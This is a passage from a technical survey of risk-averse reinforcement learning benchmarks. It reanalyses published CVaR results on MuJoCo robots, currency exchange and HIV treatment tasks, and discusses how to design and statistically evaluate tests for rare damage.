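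On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, copying the expert might have been better than anything in the table. The expert averages 727 when the penalty probability is 0.1, and most of its steps are above the speed limit of 10. Lowering the probability to 0.05 adds 3.5 for each step above the limit, which raises the average to between about 1,080 and 1,430, compared with 917 for RADAC. The comparison favors the expert somewhat, because the recorded 200-step segments mostly begin with the robot already running, while test episodes begin at rest. But 917 is only 4.6 per step, roughly the pace of the medium agent. RADAC may well have avoided the penalties by copying the slower half of the data, although a speed just below 10 would have earned about twice as much without any risk.

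### Results from 2025: the same algorithm with and without CVaR

Moghimi and Ku built their risk-averse methods on existing risk-neutral ones, so each can be compared with its original. Their objective weights the 0.2-CVaR by 0.8 and the average by 0.2. The table lists the normalised 0.2-CVaR of each risk-neutral method, then of its risk-averse version. TD3 and AC learned online, and TD3BC and AWAC learned from the medium data. All scores are averages over five runs.

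| Robot | TD3 | AC | TD3BC | AWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 76 → 93 | 40 → 89 | 43 → 39 | 37 → 48 |
| Hopper | 95 → 99 | 105 → 97 | 57 → 43 | 46 → 43 |
| Walker2D | 67 → 94 | 85 → 85 | 70 → 82 | 28 → 43 |

The risk-averse version had the higher CVaR in seven of the twelve pairs. On Hopper's recorded data, both risk-averse versions did worse, and implicit Q-learning, a risk-neutral method, did best of all, with a mean of 78 and a CVaR of 67. Implicit Q-learning had done very badly on stochastic tasks in an earlier comparison, and it did badly on Walker2D here too, with a CVaR of 4.

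Moghimi and Ku suggest that the low quantiles of the return are hard to estimate because they rest on few samples, so an objective that relies on them can make learning worse. A second possible explanation, based on the separation arithmetic, is that both objectives favour nearly the same way of moving, so adding CVaR gives little benefit to offset the noisier estimates.

Some of the online gains may come from differences other than the risk-averse objective. The risk-averse version of TD3 also had a higher average return on all three robots, for example 98 instead of 82 on HalfCheetah. Unlike ordinary TD3, it has a distributional critic and keeps track of past rewards, which could have improved learning regardless of the objective. For a portfolio task, Moghimi and Ku also trained their own offline method with all the weight on the average return. The same control on the robots would show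 how much of the gain comes from CVaR.

### When the risk-neutral variant does well on CVaR

Ma and colleagues ran this kind of control with CODAC, training one variant to maximise 0.1-CVaR and another to maximise the average return. CODAC has a distributional critic and lowers its predictions for actions that are rare in the data, so that the agent doesn't choose them because of overly optimistic estimates.

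| Robot and data | Cautious: mean | Cautious: CVaR | Neutral: mean | Neutral: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 336 | −28 | 339 | −42 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 396 | 239 | 348 | 149 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 552 | 151 | 686 | 123 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,014 | 976 | 994 | 953 |
| Hopper, mixed | 1,551 | 1,450 | 1,484 | 1,458 |
| Hopper, expert | 1,271 | 986 | 1,293 | 1,024 |
| Walker2D, medium | 1,121 | 902 | 1,537 | 1,159 |
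| Walker2D, mixed | 450 | 261 | 359 | 106 |
| Walker2D, expert | 2,057 | 1,889 | 2,170 | 2,035 |

The cautious variant had the higher CVaR on five of the nine data sets and the neutral variant on four. Ma and colleagues were surprised that the neutral variant did so well, and suspected that the mean and CVaR are "highly correlated" on these data. Their numbers fit that explanation. The variant with the higher mean also had the higher CVaR on six data sets, and on the other three the CVaRs differed by less than 30, well within the variation between runs. Ma and colleagues add that CVaR estimates vary more, which can make training unstable. This may be why the cautious variant did so much worse on Walker2D's medium data.

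One would expect this kind of correlation if the task doesn't separate the objectives. Stumbling or speeding lowers both the average and the CVaR, so a robot that runs steadily within the limit does well on both.

Ma and colleagues ran one cautious and one neutral agent, both trained on HalfCheetah's mixed data, for ten episodes. The cautious agent exceeded the speed limit in 11% of steps and the neutral agent in 54%. With an average penalty of 7 for each step above the limit, speeding reduced the neutral agent's reward by about 3.8 per step over the whole run. The neutral variant aims to maximize mean return, but its mean return was lower than the cautious variant's, so its speeding was a mistake even by its own standard. On Walker2D's mixed data, the neutral agent exceeded the tilt limit in 9% of steps and the cautious agent in 15%.

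The average speeds in the same table are puzzling. An agent that runs faster than 4 for 54% of its steps must average at least 2.16 unless it sometimes runs backward, but the published average is 2.02. The column may measure something else, so the violation rates are safer to rely on.

### The original results

In the 2021 experiments, ORAAC had the highest CVaR on all six data sets. ORAAC imitates the recorded behaviour, then slightly adjusts the imitated action to raise its 0.1-CVaR. Its risk-neutral counterpart, an offline version of D4PG, has the same imitation component and the same kind of critic but adjusts the action to raise the average return, so the two should differ mainly in their objective.

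On HalfCheetah's medium data, ORAAC had a much higher CVaR than its risk-neutral counterpart (214 against 66) and almost the same mean (331 against 341). This is probably the best evidence of risk aversion on these robots, although both policies were far below the roughly 800 that a robot could get by running steadily near the speed limit.

With the expert data, by contrast, the risk-neutral counterpart also moved most of its running into the safe region, and its CVaR was close to ORAAC's (556 against 595, with standard deviations of about 200). Armengol Urpí and colleagues explain that the recorded behaviour is mostly in the risky region and so has a low average return under the new rewards. The penalties were therefore large enough to make a risk-neutral agent slow down.

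On Walker2D's medium data, ORAAC had a mean of 1,282 and a CVaR of 751, against 308 and 31 for the risk-neutral agent. An agent with a mean of 308 has hardly learned to walk, so BEAR, another risk-neutral method, is a better comparison. It had a mean of 1,318 and a CVaR of 517. BEAR also had the higher mean and lower CVaR on Hopper's medium data (1,575 and 1,252, against 1,482 and 1,416 for ORAAC). So there is some trade-off between the two measures among the policies that these methods find. It may not be due to risk aversion, however, because BEAR differs from ORAAC in much more than its objective.

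The penalties don't explain all of the bad episodes. ORAAC's mean on HalfCheetah's expert data exceeds its CVaR by 585. Even if the robot ran steadily above the limit for all 200 steps, chance differences in the number of penalties would produce a gap of only about 540, and ORAAC spent much of its time below the limit. The robot must have run much worse in some episodes than in others. On this task, CVaR measures how reliably the robot runs as well as how risk-averse it is.

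Model selection also makes the methods harder to compare. Armengol Urpí and colleagues stopped training both risk-neutral and risk-averse methods at the point where each policy's CVaR was best. Fukazawa and colleagues chose FQL's main setting for each task by its CVaR. A risk-neutral method selected this way is partly optimised for risk, so its reported mean may be lower than it could be. Selecting each method by its own objective would avoid this.

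### A dangerous region on the way to the goal

Ma and colleagues also designed two navigation tasks in which a disc between the agent and its goal carries a random penalty. In Risky PointMass, a point moves in a square with sides of length 1. The goal is at (0.1, 0.1), and the disc is centred at (0.5, 0.5) with a radius of 0.3. The point starts at a random place outside the disc and can move up to 0.1 in each direction per step. Each step brings a penalty of 0.1 plus the distance to the goal, and each step inside the disc has a 0.1 probability of a further penalty of 50. An episode ends when the point comes within 0.1 of the goal, or after 100 steps.

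Risky Ant replaces the point with a four-legged robot. The goal is at (10, 10), and the disc is centred at (5, 5) with a radius of 3. The reward at each step is a tenth of the robot's speed minus its distance to the goal, and an episode lasts up to 200 steps. The appendix gives two penalties for the disc, 50 with probability 0.1 and 90 with probability 0.05. It also gives two distances from the goal at which the episode ends, 0.1 and 1. The penalty of 50 and the distance of 0.1 are the PointMass values, so they are probably left over from that description, and the intended penalty is probably 90 with probability 0.05. The average penalty per step in the disc is similar either way, at 5 or 4.5.

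The training data came from a risk-neutral agent, which learned online for 100 episodes with the point and 5,000 with the Ant. Each result covers 100 test episodes from the same starting positions and is averaged over five training runs. Violations are the total number of steps inside the disc.

| Agent | PointMass: mean | CVaR | Violations | Ant: mean | CVaR | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
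| CODAC, cautious | −6.1 | −14.7 | 0 | −456 | −687 | 348 |
| CODAC, neutral | −8.6 | −52.0 | 108 | −433 | −847 | 936 |
| ORAAC | −10.7 | −64.1 | 139 | −788 | −1,247 | 1,196 |
| Agent that collected the data | −7.7 | −49.9 | 94 | −866 | −1,423 | 2,247 |

On PointMass, the cautious variant never entered the disc, although it had learned from an agent that often did. Ma and colleagues rightly count this as a success, since a method that stays close to the recorded behaviour, as ORAAC does, has trouble finding a route around the disc.

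PointMass doesn't separate the two objectives, however. The direct path from the far corner, at (0.9, 0.9), spends about four steps in the disc, for an average penalty of 20. Going around takes about four more steps and adds only 3 or 4 in distance charges, so a risk-neutral agent should go around too. The published results are consistent with this. The neutral variant spent 1.08 steps per episode in the disc, which lowered its score by 5.4 on average. Without those penalties it would have scored −3.2, so the cautious variant's detours lost about 2.9 in reward but avoided 5.4 in penalties. The neutral variant may have crossed the disc because its data included too few penalties. If the data-collecting agent entered the disc about as often in training as it did in the test, its 100 episodes contained only about nine penalties.

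Lowering the penalty's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 would fix this. An agent taking the direct path from the far corner would then lose an average of 2 to penalties, less than it would lose by taking the detour. The penalties would still lower the direct path's 0.1-CVaR by about 20, so a cautious agent would take the detour. The agent would need far more than 100 training episodes to learn about such a rare penalty.

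Risky Ant comes closer to what its designers intended. With an average penalty of 4.5 per step in the disc, the neutral variant lost 42 per episode to penalties and the cautious variant lost 16. The cautious variant's other losses were about 50 higher. It therefore had a lower mean and a higher CVaR, as a risk-averse agent should. The difference in means is smaller than the neutral variant's standard deviation between runs (41), and its CVaR varied by about 309, so five runs are not enough to be sure.

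CVaR in both tasks also reflects where the episode starts. The cautious point never incurred a penalty, yet its CVaR was 8.7 below its mean. Much of that gap must come from starting far from the goal, which the agent cannot control. Computing the mean and CVaR separately for each starting position, over many episodes, would isolate the risk the agent chooses to take.

Ma and colleagues also trained CODAC on PointMass with two other risk measures. With the Wang measure, which gives most weight to bad outcomes but still counts good ones, CODAC had 7 violations, a mean of −6.0 and a CVaR of −16.8. With a measure based on how people weigh probabilities, it had 103 violations and a CVaR of −54.2, almost the same as the neutral variant. So we can use violation counts here to tell strongly risk-averse measures from weakly risk-averse ones, though not to identify a fully competent risk-neutral agent.

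### Noise on one side of the starting point

Zero-mean noise avoids penalties that are too large on average. The 2023 work on alternatives to variance and the February 2026 paper on an exponential actor-critic both use it for MuJoCo robots. In the 2026 paper's versions of Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, the robot can move in the opposite direction to avoid the noise without losing reward.

Suppose a robot moves 0.1 units per step for 500 steps, and each reward collected at a position above 3 has extra noise with a standard deviation of 10. A robot that goes right reaches the noisy region after 30 steps and collects 470 noisy rewards. The summed noise has a standard deviation of about 217, which lowers the 0.1-CVaR by about 380. A robot that goes left earns the same average reward without this risk.

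A risk-neutral robot earns the same average reward going left, away from the noise, as going right. If each training run settles on a direction by chance, about half of the risk-neutral runs will look cautious, and all of them will in about 3% of five-run experiments. As the 2024 mixture-policy paper noted, one direction may also be easier for the robot. If the noise is on the harder side, every agent avoids it, and the test can't distinguish risk-averse agents from risk-neutral ones. If the noise is on the easier side, a risk-neutral agent has a reason to enter it, and a risk-averse agent has to give up some reward to stay out. A designer should therefore train an agent without noise first, then put the noise on the side it prefers.

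A robot's third option is to wander near the start, which is why Luo and Delage dropped HalfCheetah and Ant. In the example above, a robot that runs back and forth between −3 and 3 never reaches the noise. If the reward depends on speed regardless of direction, this robot earns nearly as much as one that runs steadily away, losing only what turning takes from its speed. Its CVaR is high and its risky-region rate is zero, but it may never have learned to run in a straight line, and a risk-neutral agent with the same weakness would get the same scores.

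Rewarding only the net increase in distance from the start would remove the reward for wandering, since every step back would cancel a step out. Alternatively, the benchmark could report where each episode ends. An agent that has learned the task and avoids the noise should finish far from the start, on the side without noise, in nearly every episode, while a wandering agent finishes near the start. Even then, the robot's movements would not be random, unlike in tasks where random forces push it.

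## Randomness in the dynamics instead of the reward

A designer can also leave the reward alone and make the motion random. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) points out that an environment's inherent randomness can lie in its transitions between states, in its rewards, or in both. The robot penalties in stochastic D4RL make the reward random, whereas wind that can blow a robot over makes the transitions random, as in the windy grid of Théate and Ernst.

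Randomness in the reward and in the dynamics can produce the same spread of returns, but only randomness in the dynamics affects the agent's state. A random penalty doesn't change where a robot stands, whereas a random push moves it and may throw it off balance, so that it has to recover to avoid falling.

### Old recordings and new ones

Reward noise is easy to add to offline data. The penalty doesn't affect the recorded motion, so the designer only has to rewrite the rewards. Adding random pushes requires new episodes, preferably recorded with an agent trained under the same pushes, because a push changes the next position and every later one.

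Dynamics noise also gives the designer less control over the odds. The chance of a fall depends on how the robot moves, and a fall loses the robot the reward it would have collected afterwards. Suppose an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and a robot has two gaits. The slow gait earns 3 per step and never causes a fall. The fast gait earns 4 per step, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling at each step.

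| Gait | Mean return | 0.1-CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Fast | about 3,150 | about 410 |

These gaits separate the objectives very well because a robot that falls early loses nearly all of its return. But if the fast gait earned only 3.5 per step, its mean would be about 2,750, and a risk-neutral agent would choose the slow gait too. The designer can't calculate these numbers from a formula and has to train agents to find out whether a faster, less stable gait exists and how often it fails.

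### Hopper and Walker2D in a random wind

*One Risk to Rule Them All*, by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, introduced three families of tasks with random dynamics. In the first, a horizontal force pushes Hopper or Walker2D forwards or backwards. At each step the force changes by an amount drawn uniformly from −10% to +10% of its maximum, and it never exceeds that maximum in either direction.

| Robot | Wind | Maximum force (newtons) | Expert's average return |
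|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | moderate | 2.5 | 3,049 |
| Hopper | high | 5 | 2,035 |
| Walker2D | moderate | 7 | 4,479 |
| Walker2D | high | 12 | 4,101 |

The wind changes slowly. Starting from zero, it takes about 300 steps on average to reach its maximum in either direction, so it doesn't cancel out within an episode. Over 1,000 steps, the average force has a standard deviation of roughly a third of the maximum. Some episodes have mostly headwind and others mostly tailwind, so part of the spread in returns is outside the agent's control.

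Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes trained an expert agent in each of the four environments, along with a medium agent that reached about 40% of the expert's performance. They used these agents to record medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data sets for each environment, twelve in all. Scores are scaled so that 0 is a random policy's average return and 100 is the expert's. The objective is 0.1-CVaR.

Their method, 1R2R, learns several models of the environment from the data and trains the agent on simulated steps. At each step, it samples ten possible next states and favours those with a low estimated value. The agent learns to avoid actions whose results depend heavily on chance, as well as actions that are rare in the data, because the models' predictions for them differ. The table compares 1R2R with a version that lacks this pessimistic sampling and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a risk-neutral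 method. All scores are averages over five training runs.

| Data, robot and wind | 1R2R: mean | CVaR | No risk term: mean | CVaR | CQL: mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, Hopper, moderate | 83.6 | 43.9 | 64.5 | 33.6 | 66.9 | 34.1 |
| Replay, Hopper, high | 114.3 | 51.4 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 96.7 | 50.9 |
| Replay, Walker2D, moderate | 53.9 | 30.1 | 57.4 | 29.7 | 50.1 | 25.4 |
| Replay, Walker2D, high | 84.1 | 46.0 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 61.1 | 15.6 |
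| Expert mix, Hopper, moderate | 94.1 | 65.4 | 64.0 | 32.6 | 106.7 | 60.6 |
| Expert mix, Hopper, high | 54.1 | 35.5 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 88.3 | 47.1 |
| Expert mix, Walker2D, moderate | 72.2 | 34.8 | training diverged | | 94.2 | 72.3 |
| Expert mix, Walker2D, high | 49.9 | 10.8 | training diverged | | 104.3 | 55.5 |

These scores are weak evidence of risk aversion. Training without the risk term diverged on three of the twelve data sets. On the other nine, adding the term raised the CVaR eight times and the mean also eight times. A term that only made the agent more cautious should tend to lower the mean. More likely, the agent without the term exploited errors in its models, since the sampling step that protects against risk also protects against those errors.

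The ranking of methods suggests that the tasks separate the objectives poorly. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes compared nine methods and variants, and on ten of the twelve data sets the one with the highest CVaR also had the highest mean or tied for it. Staying upright helps with both objectives, and nobody has shown that these data contain a faster gait that is worth the extra falls. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes report a "modest tradeoff" on these robots.

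The paper also says that implicit Q-learning did very poorly on all the stochastic tasks, but its tables show that implicit Q-learning had the highest mean and CVaR (107.5 and 75.0) on Hopper's medium-expert data with moderate wind.

Scores for the two wind strengths aren't comparable, because each has its own expert. On Hopper's replay data, 1R2R's mean score rises from 83.6 in moderate wind to 114.3 in high wind, while its raw return falls from about 2,550 to about 2,320.

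Later work with these robots has aimed for high average return. *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (Luo, Pettet and colleagues, 2025) reports that its planner, L-MAP, consistently outperforms CQL, implicit Q-learning and two earlier planners in the wind. L-MAP chooses among short sequences of actions and averages over their possible outcomes.

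*In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the force as a hidden quantity that the agent can infer from its recent observations, actions and rewards. Its planner matched or outperformed strong offline methods on average return when it used a suitable length of history. An agent that remembers the last few seconds can infer the force's direction and compensate for it, so it may fall less often without being risk-averse. A fair comparison would therefore give the risk-neutral and risk-averse agents the same memory.

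### Currency exchange before a deadline

In the second task, the agent starts with 100 units of currency A and has to convert them to currency B before a deadline. It observes the time, the amount left and the exchange rate, and decides at each step what share to convert. The reward is the amount of B it receives. The rate p starts near 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and follows

dp = 0.05 · (1.5 − p) dt + 0.2 dW

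where dW is Gaussian noise. The rate drifts towards 1.5 but fluctuates widely on the way. Waiting therefore pays on average, and an agent that waits risks having to convert at a poor rate when the deadline arrives. The data come from a policy that converts a random share on 20% of steps and nothing on the rest.

A score of 100 stands for 135 units of B. The last row was calculated by hand. The other figures come from 200 test episodes at each of the last ten training iterations, averaged over five runs. RAMBO is a risk-neutral method whose model makes pessimistic predictions for actions that the data don't cover.

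| Method | Mean | 0.1-CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 78.8 | 64.0 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 80.1 | 61.3 |
| 1R2R without its risk term | 99.7 | 31.4 |
| RAMBO | 99.6 | 28.7 |
| CODAC | 74.0 | 67.6 |
| Convert everything at once | 74.1 | 67.6 |

The objectives lead to clearly different results on this task. Adding the risk term to 1R2R lowers the average result by about 28 units of B and raises the result in the worst tenth of episodes by about 44. The single-model version is nearly as cautious, even though it has no disagreement between models to avoid and can respond only to the randomness its model predicts. Most of the caution is therefore a response to the fluctuating rate, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

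The same gap appears for TD3BC, a risk-neutral method that learns from the recorded data without a model of the environment. It had a mean of 100.4 and a CVaR of 27.0.

CODAC very probably learned to convert everything at the first step, as in the last row of the table. An agent that does this receives 100 times the starting rate. Its mean is 100 units and its 0.1-CVaR is 100 − 1.755 · 5, or about 91.2. These correspond to scores of 74.1 and 67.6, which are almost identical to CODAC's published scores.

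This simple rule has a higher CVaR than 1R2R, and it requires no learned model or knowledge of how the rate moves. It may not be the best policy, but a results table for this task should include it. ORAAC and implicit Q-learning averaged exactly 0. Every conversion earns a positive reward, so these agents must have converted almost nothing.

### HIV treatment with a varying drug effect

The third task simulates a patient with HIV. Six numbers describe the concentrations of cells and viruses in the blood, and the agent sets the doses of two drugs. Each dose applies for 20 days, and an episode has 50 steps, or 1,000 days. The reward is high when the concentration of virus is low, but it includes a penalty for side effects that grows with the doses. At every step the simulator adds Gaussian noise to the effectiveness of each drug, with a standard deviation of 15% of the normal value. The offline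 data are the replay data of an agent trained until it reached about 40% of the expert's performance.

Moghimi and Ku reused the simulator and the data in 2025. On this task, their risk-averse methods weight the 0.1-CVaR by 0.6 and the average by 0.4. Their paper uses the same scale as the original paper, where an average return of about 5,558 scores 100, and tests each policy on 1,000 episodes.

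| Method | Results from | Mean | 0.1-CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | *One Risk to Rule Them All* | 73.5 | 53.9 |
| RAMBO | *One Risk to Rule Them All* | 73.3 | 52.5 |
| TD3BC | *One Risk to Rule Them All* | 70.5 | 35.8 |
| TD3BC | Moghimi and Ku | 71.8 | 37.3 |
| Risk-averse TD3BC | Moghimi and Ku | 76.0 | 43.7 |

RAMBO's CVaR is 1.4 below that of 1R2R, with standard deviations between runs of 1.8 and 0.5, and their means are nearly equal. On these results, a risk-neutral agent can do about as well as a risk-averse one. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes tuned every method's settings for the highest CVaR, including those of the risk-neutral methods, which helps RAMBO slightly in this comparison.

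Removing the risk term from 1R2R lowers its CVaR to 41.2, but the mean also falls, from 73.5 to 56.7, and some of the training runs failed outright. The drop in CVaR is therefore better evidence of unstable training than of the benefit of risk aversion.

On the HIV task, TD3BC comes close to RAMBO's mean but has a much lower CVaR, so the task can expose a poor tail that the average hides. It hasn't shown a conflict between the two measures. Moghimi and Ku also found that making methods risk-averse raised both the mean and the CVaR, offline for TD3BC and AWAC and online for AC and DSAC. In currency exchange, the bold strategy is to wait and the cautious one is to convert early. The HIV task has no equally obvious pair of strategies, so a designer who wanted to use it to separate risk-averse methods from risk-neutral ones would first have to find a treatment plan with a better average and a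 worse tail.

Such a plan may exist, since risk-averse TD3BC has a slightly higher mean than 1R2R and a CVaR about 10 lower. This is only a hint, because they are different algorithms from different papers. The two TD3BC rows agree closely, which is reassuring about the shared data, but the results for other methods differ a lot between the papers. For example, implicit Q-learning had a mean of 27.1 in the original paper and 58.4 in the later one.

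The meaning of "stochastic MuJoCo" varies between papers, which matters when collecting results across them. Moghimi and Ku use the name for robots with random penalties, while the two planning papers use it for robots in wind.

### Choosing between them

Reward noise is better when the designer needs exact odds, a known best policy, or a test that works with existing recordings. Dynamics noise is better for testing whether an agent avoids situations from which it can't recover, or whether it responds sensibly as a risk develops. In the currency task, for example, an agent can watch the rate fall and sell what it has left, whereas an agent that receives a random penalty learns of the loss only when it is too late to reduce it.

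A method meant for general use should be tested with both random rewards and random dynamics, because it can handle one and ignore the other. As printed, the 1R2R algorithm ranks its ten sampled next states only by the reward it expects from each one onwards. A random penalty that leaves the next state unchanged doesn't affect this ranking. The algorithm would then average over such penalties, just as a risk-neutral method does, and could appear risk-averse in the currency task but not on stochastic D4RL. Ranking the samples by immediate reward plus later value would fix this.

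*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alters both the dynamics and the reward for the same three robots as D4RL, but the result isn't a risk benchmark. The changes come between offline training and later online learning, so they test how well an agent adapts to a new environment.

In a more useful combination, the dynamics determine whether damage happens and the reward determines how much it matters. Suppose that a fast gait earns 4 per step and ends in a fall in only 2% of episodes, on average halfway through the 1,000 steps. Its mean return is 3,960 and its 0.1-CVaR is 3,600. The slow gait still always earns 3,000, so risk-neutral and risk-averse agents both choose the fast one. Adding a penalty for each fall can change the risk-averse agent's choice, and the penalty can be fixed because the falls are already random. Any penalty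 between 3,000 and 48,000 makes the slow gait better for an agent that maximises 0.1-CVaR, while the fast gait still has the higher mean return.

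## Making damage rare and still measuring it

A fall that happens in 2% of a robot's episodes is rare. Most published penalties occur in a far larger share of episodes, because designers set the probability of a penalty per step and an episode has many steps. Lowering that probability makes a hazard more realistic, but an agent then needs more experience to learn about it, and a test needs more episodes to detect it.

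### From odds per step to odds per episode

If each of n risky steps brings an independent penalty with probability p, an episode includes at least one penalty with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Probability per step | 20 risky steps | 200 risky steps | 1,000 risky steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 2.0% | 18% | 63% |
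| 0.00005 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) gives three MuJoCo robots penalties with probability 0.05 "to simulate very rare risks". At that rate, a robot that spends 14 steps beyond its limit is more likely than not to incur at least one.

A HalfCheetah that speeds throughout an episode takes 200 risky steps. With p = 0.1, its chance of avoiding every penalty is less than one in a billion. The number of penalties is approximately Gaussian, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.2, and the worst tenth of episodes average only about 28 penalties.

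A large, rare penalty drawn once per episode causes much greater losses in the worst episodes than small penalties drawn at every step, even when the average loss is the same. A penalty of 1,000 drawn once with probability 0.01 reduces the return by 10 on average, and so does a penalty of 1 drawn with probability 0.05 on each of 200 steps. In the worst 1% of episodes, the loss is 1,000 with the single draw and about 19 with the repeated draws.

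To get damage in a chosen share Q of episodes, a designer can set

p = 1 − (1 − Q)^(1/n), or roughly Q/n when Q is small.

For Q = 1% and n = 200, p is about 1 in 20,000. The right n is the number of risky steps a competent risk-neutral agent takes, which the designer can find by training one. An agent that spends only 20 steps in the region faces a tenth of the intended risk. Risk that grows with exposure in this way suits wear or overheating, but not a hazard the agent meets once, such as a guard.

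In the server-allocation task of *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, a surge in demand starts in any given second with probability 1 in 259,200. Episodes last an hour, so surges occur once in 72 episodes on average. In the paper's guarded maze, the guard is present in 20% of episodes and demands a random payment, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 32. The worst 5% of crossings are the quarter of guard encounters with the largest payments, which average about 76. Because the size of the loss is random as well as its occurrence, the task can test whether an agent responds to severity.

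### How CVaR dilutes rare losses

As with a single random penalty, a loss L that occurs with probability q below α lowers the α-CVaR by only about qL/α. When ordinary returns also vary, the effect is slightly smaller, because each damaged episode displaces an already fairly bad one from the worst α fraction.

Suppose three policies have Gaussian returns, except that one of them also breaks a leg in 1% of its episodes, which costs 200:

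| Policy | Mean | 0.1-CVaR | 0.01-CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: standard deviation 20, no damage | 500 | 465 | 447 |
| Fragile: standard deviation 20, loses 200 in 1% of episodes | 498 | 448 | 300 |
| Uneven: standard deviation 30, no damage | 500 | 447 | 420 |

The fragile policy has the same 0.1-CVaR as the uneven one, which never breaks anything, but its 0.01-CVaR is 120 worse. An agent trained on 0.1-CVaR would also prefer the fragile policy to the steady one for any gain above about 17 per episode. Whoever chose α is responsible for the resulting broken legs, because the agent is following its objective correctly.

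If α has to be larger than the chance of damage per episode because running many test episodes is impractical, the results should include the damage rate and the average loss when damage occurs.

Failure rates can show large differences between methods whose CVaRs are similar. On a navigation task in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, the paper's own method had a failure rate of 0%, while a competitor, D-SAC, had 10.9%. Their CVaRs were 1.70 and 1.62, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in the 1.70.

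### How many test episodes are enough

With 100 test episodes, the 0.1-CVaR is the average of the ten lowest returns, and the 0.01-CVaR is the single lowest return. If damage occurs in 1% of episodes, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 test episodes will include it. With ten test episodes, that chance rises to 90%.

A test without damage still limits how common the damage can be. If the true rate is q, the chance of N clean episodes is (1 − q)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on q of about 3/N:

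| Clean test episodes | 95% upper bound on the damage rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The smallest of these tests are common. In the robot experiments with random penalties, researchers tested each policy for 10 to 100 episodes. A policy that causes no damage in ten episodes could still cause damage in a quarter of all episodes.

A pass mark also has to allow for bad luck. If a benchmark requires 299 clean episodes as evidence that the damage rate is below 1%, a policy whose true rate is 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. Comparing two policies takes even more data. A researcher needs about 2,300 episodes per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between damage rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

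Those episodes measure one trained policy. They don't show whether the algorithm would produce an equally safe policy in another training run, so a claim about the algorithm also requires several runs, no matter how many episodes each policy is tested on.

### An interval for CVaR

For large N, the standard error of a CVaR estimate is approximately

√{ [s² + (1 − α)(VaR − CVaR)²] / (αN) }

where s² is the variance of the returns in the worst fraction α. If returns are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this gives 1.93σ/√N for the 0.1-CVaR, compared with σ/√N for the mean. The CVaR therefore needs 3.7 times as many episodes for the same precision.

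Rare damage makes the error in the estimated CVaR much larger. With 100 episodes, the standard error of the 0.1-CVaR estimate is about 4 for the steady policy and about 18 for the fragile one. Their true CVaRs differ by only 17, so telling them apart reliably takes roughly 850 episodes per policy.

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the CVaR without a formula. It draws N returns at random, with replacement, from the N test returns and computes their CVaR. After a few thousand repetitions, the interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. Greenberg and colleagues use bootstrap intervals for both the mean and the CVaR.

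The bootstrap can't account for a loss that didn't occur in the test. In 37% of 100-episode tests, the fragile policy never breaks a leg, so no resampled set includes a broken leg. The interval then runs from about 457 to 472 and excludes the true value of 448. The standard-error formula fails in the same way.

A cautious lower bound has to make room for unseen losses. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the observed distribution of returns can be from the true one. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) and *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) both use it to derive error bounds for CVaR. With probability 1 − δ, the true share of episodes below any given return exceeds the observed share by at most

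ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

A worst case consistent with the test puts this extra share ε at the lowest possible return, m. For ε below α, the lower bound is therefore

(1/α) · [ε · m + the lowest α − ε of the observed returns, each weighted by 1/N]

If ε is at least α, the bound is just m. At 95% confidence, getting a bound tighter than m takes 150 episodes for the 0.1-CVaR and about 15,000 for the 0.01-CVaR.

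The clean-episode rule often does better. No test return is below the lowest one observed, so returns below that value have a probability of at most about 3/N. Suppose that every test episode returns exactly 40 and that the lowest possible return is −200. The 95% lower bounds on the 0.1-CVaR are:

| Test episodes | From the inequality | From the clean-episode rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −200 | −31 |
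| 1,000 | −53 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 39 |

The bootstrap interval in this example would run from 40 to 40 at every sample size. A sensible report includes the bootstrap interval for the losses that occurred and the clean-episode bound for any kind of damage that did not occur.

*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) also shows why the number of episodes in the tail matters more than the total number tested. For losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it proves an error bound that depends on αN, the expected number of tail episodes. With ten tail episodes, the bound at 90% confidence is at least 0.9, almost the entire scale. If losses have no known limit, a guarantee needs some other assumption about the tail, such as the 2018 paper's assumption that the probability of a large loss shrinks at least exponentially with its size.

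### Why rare damage starves learning

Training runs into the same shortage. The standard CVaR policy gradient collects a batch of N episodes, estimates the VaR of their returns, q̂, and changes the policy in the direction

(1/(αN)) · Σ [Rᵢ ≤ q̂] · (Rᵢ − q̂) · ∇ log π(τᵢ)

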